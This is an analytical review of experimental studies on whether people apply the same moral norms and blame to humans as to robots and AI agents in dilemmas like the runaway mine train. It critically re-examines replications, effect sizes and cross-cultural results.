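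Of the remaining participants, 26% thought it was wrong for the pilot to cancel the strike and 15% thought it was wrong for him to launch it. For the two machines, more people objected to launching (28%) than to cancelling (20%). Blame followed the same pattern. After Malle and colleagues removed the overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines 7.2 points less (*d* = 0.22). A second study of 549 people, which compared the pilot with only the AI, found a difference of 9.6 points in each direction (*d* = 0.26).

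If launching counts as the action, the asymmetry is about −14 points in the first study and −19 in the second, whereas in the mine dilemma it is positive. People blame a human more than a machine for holding back from the strike, even though a pilot who can't bring himself to fire a missile near a child should be about as easy to sympathize with as anyone. Imagined agony therefore can't fully explain how people blame humans and machines.

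Malle and colleagues propose that a different justification matters here, the approval of the pilot's superiors. People see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so he can cite that approval to defend launching and has more to answer for if he cancels. A machine seems more independent, so the approval justifies launching less and makes cancelling less blameworthy than it would be for the pilot.

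This preserves the broader idea that people grant humans and machines different justifications, but it also makes that idea harder to refute. If a human gets less blame for inaction in one story because of agony and more in another because of orders, researchers could explain almost any pattern afterwards by some justification. Testing the idea requires changing the justification and seeing whether blame changes with it.

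Malle and colleagues tried this in a third study, with 556 people. Some participants read that the pilot had checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide for himself. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the authorized pilot received only 8.5 points more. The gap was smaller, as predicted, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = .07). The study also made the drone seem less independent by using the word "autonomous" only once. The asymmetry between pilot and drone was not significant in this study (*d* = 0.11, p = .24). It had been significant in the first study, but that contrast doesn't show that the wording changed it. *AI in the Sky* describes the evidence from the third study as tentative.

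Malle and colleagues attribute some of the blame for cancelling to the pilot's obligation to the military command structure. But an obligation to respect the commanders' decision sounds like a norm, and if people think it binds a pilot more than a machine, they hold the two to different norms. Malle and colleagues can answer that they measured norms by asking what each agent should do, and the answers were practically the same. The main objection to their case is that this question may miss some relevant differences.

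### Could a hidden difference in norms explain the blame?

Someone who believes the norms differ can argue that yes-or-no questions are too crude to detect the difference. Two people who think the agent should act give the same answer, even if one considers acting the better choice and the other considers it an absolute duty. If people hold the robot to the same norm more *strongly* than the human, the percentages could match while the robot gets more blame for violating it. Malle and colleagues themselves write that violating a stronger obligation naturally leads to more blame.

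Yes-or-no answers seem to miss differences in how much weight people give each norm. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 of the 1,002 participants said both that switching the train was impermissible and that the agent should do it. Presumably they thought two norms applied, and the questions didn't let them say how much each one mattered. Participants also explained their answers, and a language model sorted the explanations by theme. The difference between killing someone and letting people die came up in 14.2% of explanations about the repairman but only 7.2% of those about the robot. Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory. Still, if people give that difference more weight when judging a human, then by the definition used earlier they are applying a somewhat different norm, regardless of how many answer yes or no.

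Malle and his co-authors reply that they tested for a difference in norms in the most direct way available. Before participants knew the agent's decision, they were asked what the agent should do or was permitted to do. US participants gave similar answers for human and machine agents but blamed them differently. Komatsu and colleagues' analysis of people who said the rescue was permitted strengthens this reply, because these people all gave the same answer about the norm, yet the blame gap was larger among them than in the full sample.

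Rough arithmetic also supports the reply, because a difference in how many people hold the norm is probably too small to produce the gap in blame. Suppose that people who think the agent should act give it 50 points more blame for standing by than everyone else does, which is a generous assumption. If the share of participants who hold this view is 5.6 percentage points higher for the robot, as in Chen and Xie's sample, its average blame rises by about 3 points. Even at the top of the interval, 13 percentage points, it rises by only 6 or 7. The actual gap was about 9 points in the chute experiment and 17 in the 2015 experiment. The objection therefore has to rely on a difference in how strongly people hold the norm.

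That version of the objection remains open, and it is partly a dispute about what counts as an excuse. Some people may think the repairman should have acted but forgive him because it was so hard, in which case they hold him to the same norm as the robot. Others may think nobody has to kill a man with their own hands, in which case he had no duty to act and there was nothing to forgive. Both groups would give him little blame, and a yes-or-no question about what he should do separates them only if the second group reliably answers no. A better test would be to ask people *how strongly* each agent is obliged to act, then compare blame among those who gave the two agents the same rating. If they still blamed the robot more for standing by, stronger expectations of it could not be the reason.

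## The case that people use one standard for both

A simpler view is that people judge the action and care little about who did it. This goes further than the view Malle and his co-authors now hold, because it covers blame as well as norms. If this view is right, people will judge a repairman and a robot equally harshly when they make the same choice with the same knowledge.

The strict version of this view predicts that people will give the same act equal ratings whether a human or a machine does it. A looser version holds that people reason about humans and machines in the same way but may start from different beliefs about them. Someone who thinks a robot can't intend harm could blame it less than a human and still be applying one standard. The looser version is more plausible, but it is also consistent with a lot of evidence that would count against the strict one.

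### When an agent clearly breaks a rule

Meier and colleagues studied cases where a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harmful outcome. They ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent more if it broke a norm, and the increase did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, regardless of which was the human.

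This is decent evidence that people mark down a machine about as much as a person for breaking a rule. It is less directly relevant to the mine dilemma, where neither choice clearly follows the rules. Sundvall and colleagues suggested that people may judge all agents alike when the right answer is obvious, which could explain this result. People who see a human and a machine side by side may also try harder to be consistent than people who read only about a robot.

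Findings on shared tasks are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two earlier findings about driving. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made errors, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested.

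Jaime Banks looked at a wider range of misbehaviour. In an online survey, 402 Americans watched videos of either a young woman or a humanoid robot, both called Ray, responding to moral dilemmas. The dilemmas covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty, the six basic concerns that Moral Foundations Theory says people's moral intuitions respond to. Ray either upheld the relevant value every time or violated it every time. For all six values, participants judged violating the value to be worse than upholding it, and it made almost no difference whether Ray was a woman or a robot. Maninger and Shank (2022) cite this work in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* as evidence that moral judgments are "agent-agnostic".

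In a laboratory version, 92 people put the dilemmas to Ray in person. The results were broadly similar, except on fairness. On a 7-point scale of goodness, people rated the robot's fair answer 6.3 on average and the human's 4.9, while they rated the robot's unfair answer 2.1 and the human's 4.4. Fairness made a larger difference to the robot's ratings, which fits Kneer and Viehoff's finding that people want fairness from an AI more than from a human. But only 34 people met the human, and because the robot was too large to move between sessions, the earlier visitors met the robot and the later ones met the human. The difference could therefore reflect differences between the earlier and later visitors.

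In the survey, the type of agent affected responsibility ratings only for the liberty dilemma, and negligibly. In the laboratory, however, people's trust in the human depended on both how badly she had behaved and how responsible they held her for it, while their trust in the robot depended on its behaviour, more or less regardless of responsibility. People can apparently agree that two answers are equally bad and still hold the speakers to account differently.

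### How close counts as the same

Much of this evidence consists of differences that were not statistically significant. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often misread such results as showing no effect. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that even a very large study can't show that a difference is exactly zero, because every sample varies around the true value.

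Researchers can, however, show that a difference is too small to matter. For this they must first choose a margin, δ, below which they would not care about the difference. They then run two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, and the other whether they rule out +δ or higher. If both succeed, the true difference probably lies between the margins, and the researchers can call the groups equivalent. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside the margins:

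−δ < lower end of the interval, and upper end of the interval < δ

Chen and Xie preregistered their experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data, and recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. In both the repairman group and the robot group, 71.1% said it was permissible to divert the mine train. The groups differed by 5.6 points on whether the agent should divert it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .143).

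Chen and Xie conclude that people judge humans and machines comparably, but they do not test for equivalence. The table gives a rough equivalence test, assuming 250 people per agent. Its widest margin, 13 percentage points, is the difference in permissibility judgments that Malle and colleagues found in 2015.

| Question | Robot minus repairman | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? | Within 10? | Within 13? |
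|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is diverting the train permissible? | 0 | −7 to 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should the agent divert it? | 5.6 | −1 to 12 | No | No | Yes |

These data count fairly strongly against a difference as large as the one in 2015. They can't rule out a difference of 5 points on either question, and for "should" the best guess is that one exists. Settling this would take a much larger study. For the permission question, researchers would need about 1,400 readers per agent to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 5 points, even if there were no true difference. They would also have to choose the margin in advance, so that they couldn't pick one to fit the results.

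The other studies support weaker conclusions. Meier and colleagues' key result is a null result about a difference between two differences, which is hard to estimate precisely. Their three studies averaged about 210 people each. If every participant had rated one agent once, on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, the 95% interval would have extended about 16 points on either side of the estimate. Repeated ratings from the same people would have narrowed it. The survey about Ray used a significance threshold of .008 instead of .05 to allow for the number of tests. This is sensible when looking for differences, but it also makes a null result more likely.

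Maninger and Shank found a difference that is statistically significant but hardly matters. They wrote pairs of short scenarios in which a human or an artificial agent does the same objectionable thing. In one pair, a weight-loss kiosk or the person working at it tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In their second experiment, 281 people rated the wrongness of the violations on a 5-point scale, averaging 3.56 for humans and 3.41 for artificial agents (p = .026). The 90% interval for the gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.26 points, though it may be a little wider because each person contributed several ratings. Someone who considers a third of a point negligible could reasonably call these judgments equivalent.

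But equal averages can hide larger differences in particular cases. When the violation was disrespect for authority, 39% of participants saw nothing morally wrong in the artificial agent's behaviour, compared with 18% for the human's. In one of these scenarios, a robot turns its back and moves away while its user questions its work. People mind this less than an employee doing it to a boss, perhaps because they don't think the robot owes anyone respect.

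### Equally wrong, unequally blamed

The strict version of the view fits blame ratings less well than wrongness ratings. In the same experiment by Maninger and Shank, participants gave humans an average blame rating of 3.88 out of 5 and artificial agents 2.34. That gap is about ten times the gap in wrongness ratings.

A defender of the looser version can reply that participants also believed different things about the two agents. They saw 82% of the human violations as intentional but only 44% of the artificial ones, and they thought the artificial agents had much less ability to change the outcome. When Maninger and Shank adjusted for these beliefs, along with the agent's reasons, its responsibility to do differently and the wrongness of the act, most of the difference in blame disappeared. One would expect this if people applied the same standard to both agents but believed different things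 about them.

However, the formula was not quite the same for humans and machines. When Maninger and Shank let each factor's weight differ between the two, wrongness and ability raised blame less for machines, except in scenarios about harm, where none of the weights differed significantly. Like the model by Hidalgo and colleagues, the analysis treats people's perceptions of the agent as inputs, but someone who has already decided not to blame a kiosk may report that it had no choice.

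Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, avoided some of this by stating in the story what the agent knew. Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company, uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't, and the weather determines whether local people fall ill. Each of the 513 people in the final sample read one of the twelve versions.

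Stuart and Kneer expected people to judge the human most harshly and the robot least. But the type of agent had almost no effect on how wrong people judged the act to be (p = .758, partial eta squared .001), while whether the agent knew about the pollution had a large effect (partial eta squared .189). That knowledge made the act seem worse to a similar degree for all three agents. Participants were also about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the human did, even when the same screen included more cautious wording such as "had information". This is some of the best evidence for a single standard, because people seem to have readily applied the ordinary idea of a guilty mind to a robot.

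But the robot again got less blame. Stuart and Kneer call the effect of agent type small, at a partial eta squared of .038. With only two groups, that would be a *d* of about 0.4, which isn't negligible. The gap was concentrated in the versions where people fell ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants even blamed it slightly less if people fell ill than if nobody did (p = .047). This result is strange and barely significant, so it needs replication. Stuart and Kneer suggest, as one possible explanation, that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible.

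*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment that swapped the roles of an AI and its user in a story about hacking bank accounts, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out. The results were consistent with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blame a system less than a human for the same decision. People who think a machine contributed less to a harm have a reason to blame it less, although causing a harm is not the same as deserving blame for it.

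The search for a responsible human would also fit the trade-off that Meier and colleagues found, in which blaming one agent more means blaming another less. Nguyen and colleagues observed something similar when 199 mock jurors divided fault for harms involving generative AI. Only 36% assigned any to the AI system. When these jurors learned that an AI can't legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim or the user. The shares had to total 100%, so the jurors had to move it somewhere, but they could have given it all to the company that deployed the system.

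These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people blame humans and machines equally. They also fit poorly with the view that people are more lenient toward humans, because here they are more lenient toward the machine. In the mine story, people blame the robot more for standing by, and nobody else is there to take the blame. Jarvis works for a company, which could take some of it. Having someone else to blame may therefore matter as much as whether the agent is a machine, though none of these experiments varied that factor separately.

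Equal blame ratings for machines and humans could conceal two different standards if people use "blame" in a moral sense only for humans. One can blame a fuse for a power cut, for example, without thinking that the fuse did anything immoral. *Crossed Wires* reports six studies in which participants tended to assign responsibility and blame to an artifact that violated a norm. The evidence suggested that they were using both words in a broadly normative sense rather than a distinctively moral one.

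### When the programmers come into view

Chen and Xie's other two groups read about the same advanced repair robot but were also told that the company's engineers had programmed it. One group judged what the robot may and should do, and the other judged what the engineers may and should program it to do.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
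|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot, with no mention of engineers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers reduced approval of the robot diverting the train by about 9 percentage points when participants were asked whether it was permissible (p = .029) and 10 points when asked whether the robot should do it (p = .008). When participants judged the engineers themselves, approval on the "should" question was 13 points lower than for the robot alone (p = .001). Approval was also about 8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman on both questions, but with p-values of .050 and .058, this is only suggestive evidence that people hold programmers to a stricter norm than an ordinary person at the switch.

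The overall pattern looks more robust than some of these comparisons. Comparing the two groups that read about engineers with the two that didn't gives a drop of about 9 points on each question, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 15. Chen and Xie did not plan that comparison, but it uses all their participants. The drop didn't vary noticeably with how much people knew about AI.

People judged the robot much like the repairman as long as the story didn't mention who had made it. When the story mentioned the engineers, fewer people permitted the robot to divert the train than permitted the repairman to (p = .027), the reverse of the 2015 difference. This complicates the claim of a single standard. Participants presumably already knew that people program robots, so it is a little odd that a reminder mattered. Without the reminder, they may have pictured the robot as an independent character,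 closer to a mechanical repairman than to a product.

A defender of the single standard could reply that the reminder changed the act people were judging, because flipping a switch in an emergency differs from deciding at a desk that a machine will kill one person to save four. Chen and Xie accept that people may be applying the same principles to different facts, and they offer two accounts of what those facts might be.

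One account, called institutionalization, is that a repairman who diverts the train makes a tragic exception, while engineers who program a robot to do so set a standing rule for every similar case. People might accept the sacrifice once and still reject it as a policy. The other account, delegated action, is that people object to giving such a decision to a machine at all, whatever it then does. The two can also work together, since someone may oppose delegation because it replaces case-by-case judgment with a rule.

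In their written explanations, 7.6% of participants who judged the robot alone mainly objected to a robot making life-and-death decisions, as did 12.4% of those who judged it with its engineers mentioned. This fits delegated action. But only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers, who do the delegating, mainly raised this objection, although approval had fallen about as far. Institutionalization seems to explain that group's judgments better. The percentages are small and come from an exploratory analysis, so they can't show which account is right.

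Changing the repairman's story would be a fairly easy way to test the two explanations against each other. Suppose the company's handbook instructs every repairman to divert a runaway train towards the smaller number of people. Approval should fall for the repairman too if people object to the standing rule, but stay the same if they object to delegating the decision to a machine. Another version could vary whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, which Chen and Xie didn't specify. People may see a written rule as more deliberate than behaviour that no engineer chose directly, and judge it more strictly.

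## Does the result return when the mine train study is repeated?

The three views predict different results for repeats of the mine study. If people hold machines to different norms, the differences that Malle and colleagues found in 2015 should return for permission, wrongness and blame. If people share one set of norms and only blame differs, only the difference in blame should return. If the strict version of the one-standard view is right, none of the differences should return.

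Chen and Xie did not find the permission difference again in their larger sample. The evidence on wrongness and blame is harder to interpret because few of the repeats are direct replications, which use the same materials and measures as the original. Most keep the story and the questions but add pictures, reword the decision or change how the agent intervenes.

### Three experiments with pictures

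Malle and Scheutz ran three experiments of this kind for *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). They wanted to know what people imagine when reading about "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", so they had an artist draw a human repairman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and a stationary AI that watches the mine through surveillance cameras. The two robots had the same written description and differed only in their drawings.

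The first experiment had 633 participants, some of whom saw one picture while others saw five. Half read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read "direct the train toward the single miner". Malle and Scheutz included the second wording because, in other studies from their laboratory, the asymmetry had disappeared when the text emphasized the victim.

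With the neutral wording, participants gave the human 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for standing by. They gave the mechanical robot 24.0 for switching and 31.4 for standing by. Switching drew 20.1 points more blame than standing by for the human, but 7.4 points less for the robot. The asymmetry, which is the difference between those two gaps, was 27.5 points (p = .014). With the wording that emphasized the victim, it was practically zero.

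Malle and Scheutz tested each wording separately and do not report a test of the difference between them. Judging by their statistics, that difference is about 28 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 58, so this experiment alone can't establish that the wording matters. The earlier studies in their laboratory make it more plausible that it does.

Scheutz and Malle also used the phrase "direct the train toward the single miner" in the story and questions of the experiment in which the single miner's death was a means of saving the others. They found no difference between human and robot. If the wording matters, it alone might have removed the asymmetry, so the result is weak evidence that people treat the two agents alike when someone's death is a means.

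The asymmetry did not return in the second, larger experiment (941 participants), even with neutral wording. Participants blamed every type of agent more for switching the train than for standing by. The gap was 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot, an asymmetry of only 4.7 points. Malle and Scheutz call this a failure to replicate and say they can't explain why people blamed the mechanical robot in the same pattern as the human.

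They then ran a simpler third experiment with 423 people. They dropped the wording about the victim and had the agent open a chute instead of flipping a switch. Some participants read only the text, and others also saw one picture of the agent. Participants who saw no picture gave the human 53.0 points for acting and 22.3 for standing by, and the robot 26.4 for either decision. Those who saw a picture gave the human 49.9 for acting and 32.2 for standing by, and the mechanical robot 33.6 for acting and 38.7 for standing by.

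Both results are in the expected direction, but neither is strong. The result with a picture is marginal (p = .08). For the text alone, Malle and Scheutz report p = .031, but the statistic they report with it, F(1, 175) = 3.55, gives a two-sided p-value of about .06. The reported value would fit a one-sided test, or a test that included the AI as a third agent.

### How large is the blame asymmetry?

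The table puts the 2016 results next to those from 2015.

| Experiment | Version | Asymmetry in blame (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, first | Text only | 16 |
| 2015, second | Text only | 37 |
| 2016, first | Pictures, neutral wording | 27.5 |
| 2016, first | Pictures, wording that emphasizes the victim | About 0 |
| 2016, second | Pictures | 4.7 |
| 2016, third | Text only, chute | 30.7 |
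| 2016, third | One picture, chute | 22.8 |

These estimates vary widely and are very imprecise. Each estimate from the first and third experiments of 2016 has a 95% interval that extends more than 20 points either way. For the second experiment, the interval probably extends about 13 points either way, if the printed gaps cover both wordings. Sampling error could produce this much variation among the five 2016 results (p is about .13 in a rough test). Their average, weighted by precision, is about 12 points, with an interval from roughly 4 to 21. This average is close to the 15 points or so implied by the later US average from Scheutz and Malle.

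If the true asymmetry is 15 points, an experiment with 40 readers per version would produce a significant result about one time in four. Malle and Scheutz had roughly that many in the first experiment with neutral wording, and about 30 in the third. For an 80% chance of a significant result, an experiment would need about 170 readers per version, or almost 700 people to compare one robot with one human. A small but real effect would therefore produce about what we see, which is one clear success, one failure and some marginal results, though a smaller effect and some luck could produce the same pattern.

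A bigger worry is that one group of researchers ran all of these experiments. The independent repeat by Hidalgo and colleagues had only 200 participants and could easily have missed a difference of 15 points. So its null result doesn't refute the asymmetry, but it isn't very reassuring either.

### Less blame for acting, or more for standing by?

For four of the results, the averages show which decision produced the asymmetry.

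| Experiment | Robot's blame minus human's for acting | Robot's blame minus human's for standing by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, second | −20 | 17 |
| 2016, first, neutral wording | −23.9 | 3.6 |
| 2016, third, text only | −26.6 | 4.1 |
| 2016, third, one picture | −16.3 | 6.5 |

In the 2016 results, most of the asymmetry came from people blaming the robot less than the human for acting. Scheutz and Malle later attributed the asymmetry to sympathy for a human who can't bring himself to act, but that doesn't explain why a robot that does act should get 16 to 27 points less blame.

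However, these averages include participants who rejected the machine as a target of blame, often by setting blame to zero. In the three experiments, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of those who judged a machine rejected it. If everyone who rejected it in the first experiment gave a zero, the remaining participants gave the mechanical robot an average of about 37 points for acting and 49 for standing by. That is 11 points less than the human received for acting and 21 points more for standing by. Not everyone who rejected the machine will have given a zero, so the real shift is probably smaller. Still, which decision produces the asymmetry depends heavily on whether these participants are included.

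The asymmetry itself depends on them much less. In the first experiment, it stayed the same when Malle and Scheutz left out the 56 people who rejected the mechanical robot as a target of blame. In the second, it grew somewhat but was still not significant (p = .14), and in the third, the p-value for the illustrated version fell from .08 to .06. If spurious zeros had created the asymmetry, it should have shrunk each time.

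In the second experiment, zeros may even have hidden part of the result. Participants rejected the question more often when the robot stood by than when it acted, so their zeros would have lowered its blame for standing by in particular. That can't fully explain the failure to replicate, since the result was still not significant without those participants.

Malle and Scheutz also found that the asymmetry did not vary with people's education, religiosity, politics or interest in science fiction and robotics. Only willingness to judge a robot at all reliably made a difference. They write that people who are willing to do so show the asymmetry "quite reliably", which seems a bit overstated given p-values of .14 and .06.

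### The wrongness result does not return

In 2015 the asymmetry was most dramatic for wrongness, at 51 percentage points.

None of the three later experiments found a significant asymmetry in wrongness. The second found a hint of one among people who saw four pictures (p = .06), but it was not distinguishable from chance when Malle and Scheutz analysed all four agents. They reported percentages for the third experiment. Scheutz and Malle's means version of the story allows the same calculation, using only the agent each participant judged first.

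| Experiment | Human acts | Human stands by | Robot acts | Robot stands by | Asymmetry (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, second | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% | 51 |
| 2016, third | 25% | 20% | 18% | 24% | 11 |
| Means version | 39% | 14% | 33% | 18% | 10 |

Both repeats gave results in the same direction as the original but only about a fifth as large. Their average is about 11 points, with an interval from roughly −5 to 26, which barely overlaps the 2015 result's interval of about 25 to 77. Sampling error might explain the varying results for blame, but it is a much less convincing explanation here. Either the 2015 figure was far too high, or something specific to that version of the story produced it.

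People's judgments of the human repairman changed the most between 2015 and the third experiment of 2016. The share who said it was wrong for him to act fell from 49% to 25%, while the two figures for the robot moved by only 5 or 6 points. So the original result may have depended less on special expectations of robots than on unusually harsh judgments of the repairman.

Malle and Scheutz say that their laboratory's other recent studies also usually showed no wrongness asymmetry, or only a weak one. They suggest that participants hesitate to call either decision in the mine wrong because there are good reasons for both. That hesitation could make a small difference hard to detect with a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of question produced such a large difference in 2015.

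In the first experiment of 2016, the difference between the mechanical robot and the human also changed with the number of pictures. With one picture, fewer people condemned the robot (14%) than the human (27%), whichever decision the agent made. With five pictures, more people condemned the robot (27%) than the human (20%). The interaction was significant (p = .02), but nobody had predicted it, and the humanoid robot and the AI did not follow the same pattern. With so many combinations to test, this result could easily be a fluke.

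### Only for mechanical robots?

Malle and Scheutz's main conclusion in 2016 was that the blame asymmetry holds for mechanical-looking robots but not for humanoid ones. In the first experiment with neutral wording, participants blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for switching the train than for standing by, and the gap for the human was in the same direction and about twice as large. In the third experiment, the pattern of blame again did not differ significantly between the humanoid robot and the human.

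But this conclusion rests on the mechanical robot differing significantly from the human while the humanoid one did not. When Malle and Scheutz compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, their gaps differed by 17.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .11). The second experiment doesn't support the conclusion either, because people blamed all the agents in the human pattern. The comparison is otherwise good, since only the drawing changed, and is worth repeating with several times as many people.

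The stationary AI makes the result harder to interpret. It looked the least human, yet people also blamed it more for acting than for standing by. So it can't simply be that the more an agent looks like a person, the more people blame it like one. Malle and Scheutz suggest that films have given people an idea of a humanoid robot but not of an AI, so people judge the AI by what would be right or wrong for anyone. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result and had no direct evidence for it.

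The researchers thought the mechanical robot might strike people as more rational and less affected by guilt or concern for its reputation. In the third experiment, participants also rated whether robots can feel pain or fear and whether they can think and control themselves. The pictures made no difference to these ratings. However, the questions were about robots in general, so the humanoid drawing could still have made that robot seem more like a person.

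### Robots that only give advice

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, changed the robot's role from deciding to advising. In their version of the mine story, a repairman and an assistant, who is either a human or a robot, notice the runaway train together. The repairman has to decide what to do, and he quickly asks the assistant for an opinion. The assistant suggests either switching the train or leaving it on its path. Participants judge the assistant without learning what the repairman does.

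Starr and colleagues recruited 555 people and assigned twice as many to the robot as to the human, because they expected to exclude many of those who read about the robot. They excluded the 38.9% of that group who rejected the robot as a target of blame. They excluded another 18% of the whole sample, who either thought that merely giving advice could not deserve blame or divided the blame between the assistant and the repairman. That left between 71 and 77 people for each version.

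| Advice | Blame for human assistant (0–10) | Blame for robot assistant (0–10) | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.26 (−0.05 to 0.58) |
| Do not switch it | 3.4 | 5.3 | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) |

Participants blamed the robot more overall. Starr and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without a given effect fit the data. Models that included the type of assistant fitted about 122 times better than models that left it out. For the asymmetry, the factor was 0.44, which is slight evidence against it, though they treat the result as inconclusive.

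The asymmetry is about 10 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from roughly −4 to 24. This is close to the average for the 2016 experiments, but the study is too small to confirm it. The higher overall blame for the robot is new, since the mechanical robot's published averages in 2016 were lower overall than the human's. Part of the change may come from the exclusions, because removing people who refuse to blame a robot raises the robot's average blame. People may also dislike the idea of a robot recommending who should die.

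This study also bears on the sympathy explanation, because an assistant who gives advice doesn't have to flip the switch. Starr and colleagues conclude that this sympathy may not extend to human advisers, because participants blamed them about equally for either recommendation and trusted them less when they recommended doing nothing. That seems right, but participants still gave the human 19 points less blame (out of 100) than the robot for recommending inaction. A general tendency to blame robot advisers more may account for about half of that gap, since the difference was 9 points when they recommended action. If sympathy doesn't explain the rest, something else does, and it could also affect judgments in the original story.

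Blame is also a poor predictor of which assistant people would prefer. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants trusted assistants who recommended switching the train more than those who did not (4.7 and 3.9), whether the assistant was human or robot. In the first experiment of 2016, people rated agents who switched the train as more trustworthy, intelligent and likeable. They did so even for the human repairman, although they blamed him more for switching.

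### What is left of the 2015 result

The blame asymmetry is the part of the 2015 finding most likely to be real. It has returned often enough to take seriously, and it remains when people who won't blame a robot are excluded. My best guess from the US experiments is that the asymmetry is about 10 to 15 points, well below the 37 in the second experiment of 2015, and perhaps close to zero when the text draws attention to the victim.

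The large wrongness asymmetry has not replicated, and it was the strongest evidence from the mine train dilemma that people hold robots to different norms. This favours the view that norms are shared and only blame differs, but it doesn't confirm every part of that view. The claim that people single out the robot for blame when it does nothing is less secure than the blame asymmetry itself, because it depends on how researchers handle participants who reject the question. A large US study by an independent team, with neutral wording and results reported both with and without those participants, would do more to settle this than another small variation on the story.

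## Do the results hold in Japan, China and Europe?

Most of the evidence for the blame asymmetry comes from people in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect different things of robots. Soon after the original study, Takanori Komatsu tried the mine story in Japan and published a short 2016 paper titled *Japanese students apply same moral norms to humans and robot agents*. He used a translation of the story and did not find the American pattern of blame, according to a 2021 paper by Komatsu and colleagues.

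*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also mentions a finding that neither the type of agent nor its decision affected how wrong people thought the decision was. It cites the 2021 paper for this, but that paper reports no wrongness judgments, so the finding probably comes from Komatsu's earlier study.

This null result is hard to interpret. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz say that several differences in method make it difficult to compare with the American study, but they don't list them. One obvious difference is that Komatsu's participants were students. Translation could be another, since a slightly harsher word for "blame" can change people's answers as easily as a different culture can.

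### Three predictions about Japan

The 2021 study was a more careful attempt. One professional translator put the mine story into Japanese, and a second translated it back into English without seeing the original. The researchers compared the two English texts and revised the Japanese to remove small discrepancies. This procedure, called back-translation, catches errors of meaning, but it can't guarantee that a word is equally strong in both languages.

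In the first experiment, Komatsu and colleagues analysed the answers of 503 Japanese adults who had read the switch version on a crowdsourcing site. In the second, Japanese students and American crowdworkers read the chute version. The researchers made a separate prediction for each kind of answer:

- **Disqualification:** fewer people in Japan would reject the robot as a target of moral judgment, because Japanese culture supposedly sees robots as humanlike helpers.
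- **Norms:** Japanese participants would permit the robot to make the sacrifice more readily than the human, while Americans would treat the two alike.
- **Blame:** the asymmetry would be the same in both countries, because people everywhere work out an agent's intentions and reasons before blaming it.

Awad and colleagues surveyed 70,000 people in 42 countries and found that the Japanese were somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person for several. They attributed this to low relational mobility, meaning that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives. Komatsu and colleagues reasoned that a robot has no such relationships, so they predicted that the Japanese reluctance would apply to the repairman but not to the robot.

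| | Japan, switch | Japan, chute | US, chute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment | 16.3% | 18.7% | 25.1% |
| Robot may intervene | 64.7% | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Human may intervene | 54.8% | 39.7% | 56.8% |

Disqualification rates differed as predicted, but the difference is probably smaller than it first looked. Komatsu and colleagues compared a disqualification rate of 16.3% in their first experiment with an average of 32.0% in the three American experiments of 2016. When they ran the same study in both countries, the gap shrank from about 16 percentage points to 6 (p = .04), which is less than the variation among the American experiments. The remaining gap came from judgments of blame, since only 4.6% in both countries rejected the robot when explaining what it was permitted to do.

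Komatsu and colleagues concluded that their prediction about norms failed in the first experiment and held in the second. In the first, Japanese participants permitted the robot more than the human (p = .03), but Americans had done the same in 2015, by a similar margin. In the second, only the Japanese participants did so, and the difference between the countries was significant (p = .04).

The prediction looks better when all the evidence is combined. The Japanese gap was about 10 points in the switch story and 11 in the chute story, with a pooled 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16 points. The American gap that counted against the prediction in the first experiment came from a small sample, and Chen and Xie did not find it again in a much larger one. So the best evidence that people permit a robot to do something they would forbid a human, at least when the victim's death is a side effect,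 comes from Japan rather than the United States, where the claim originated.

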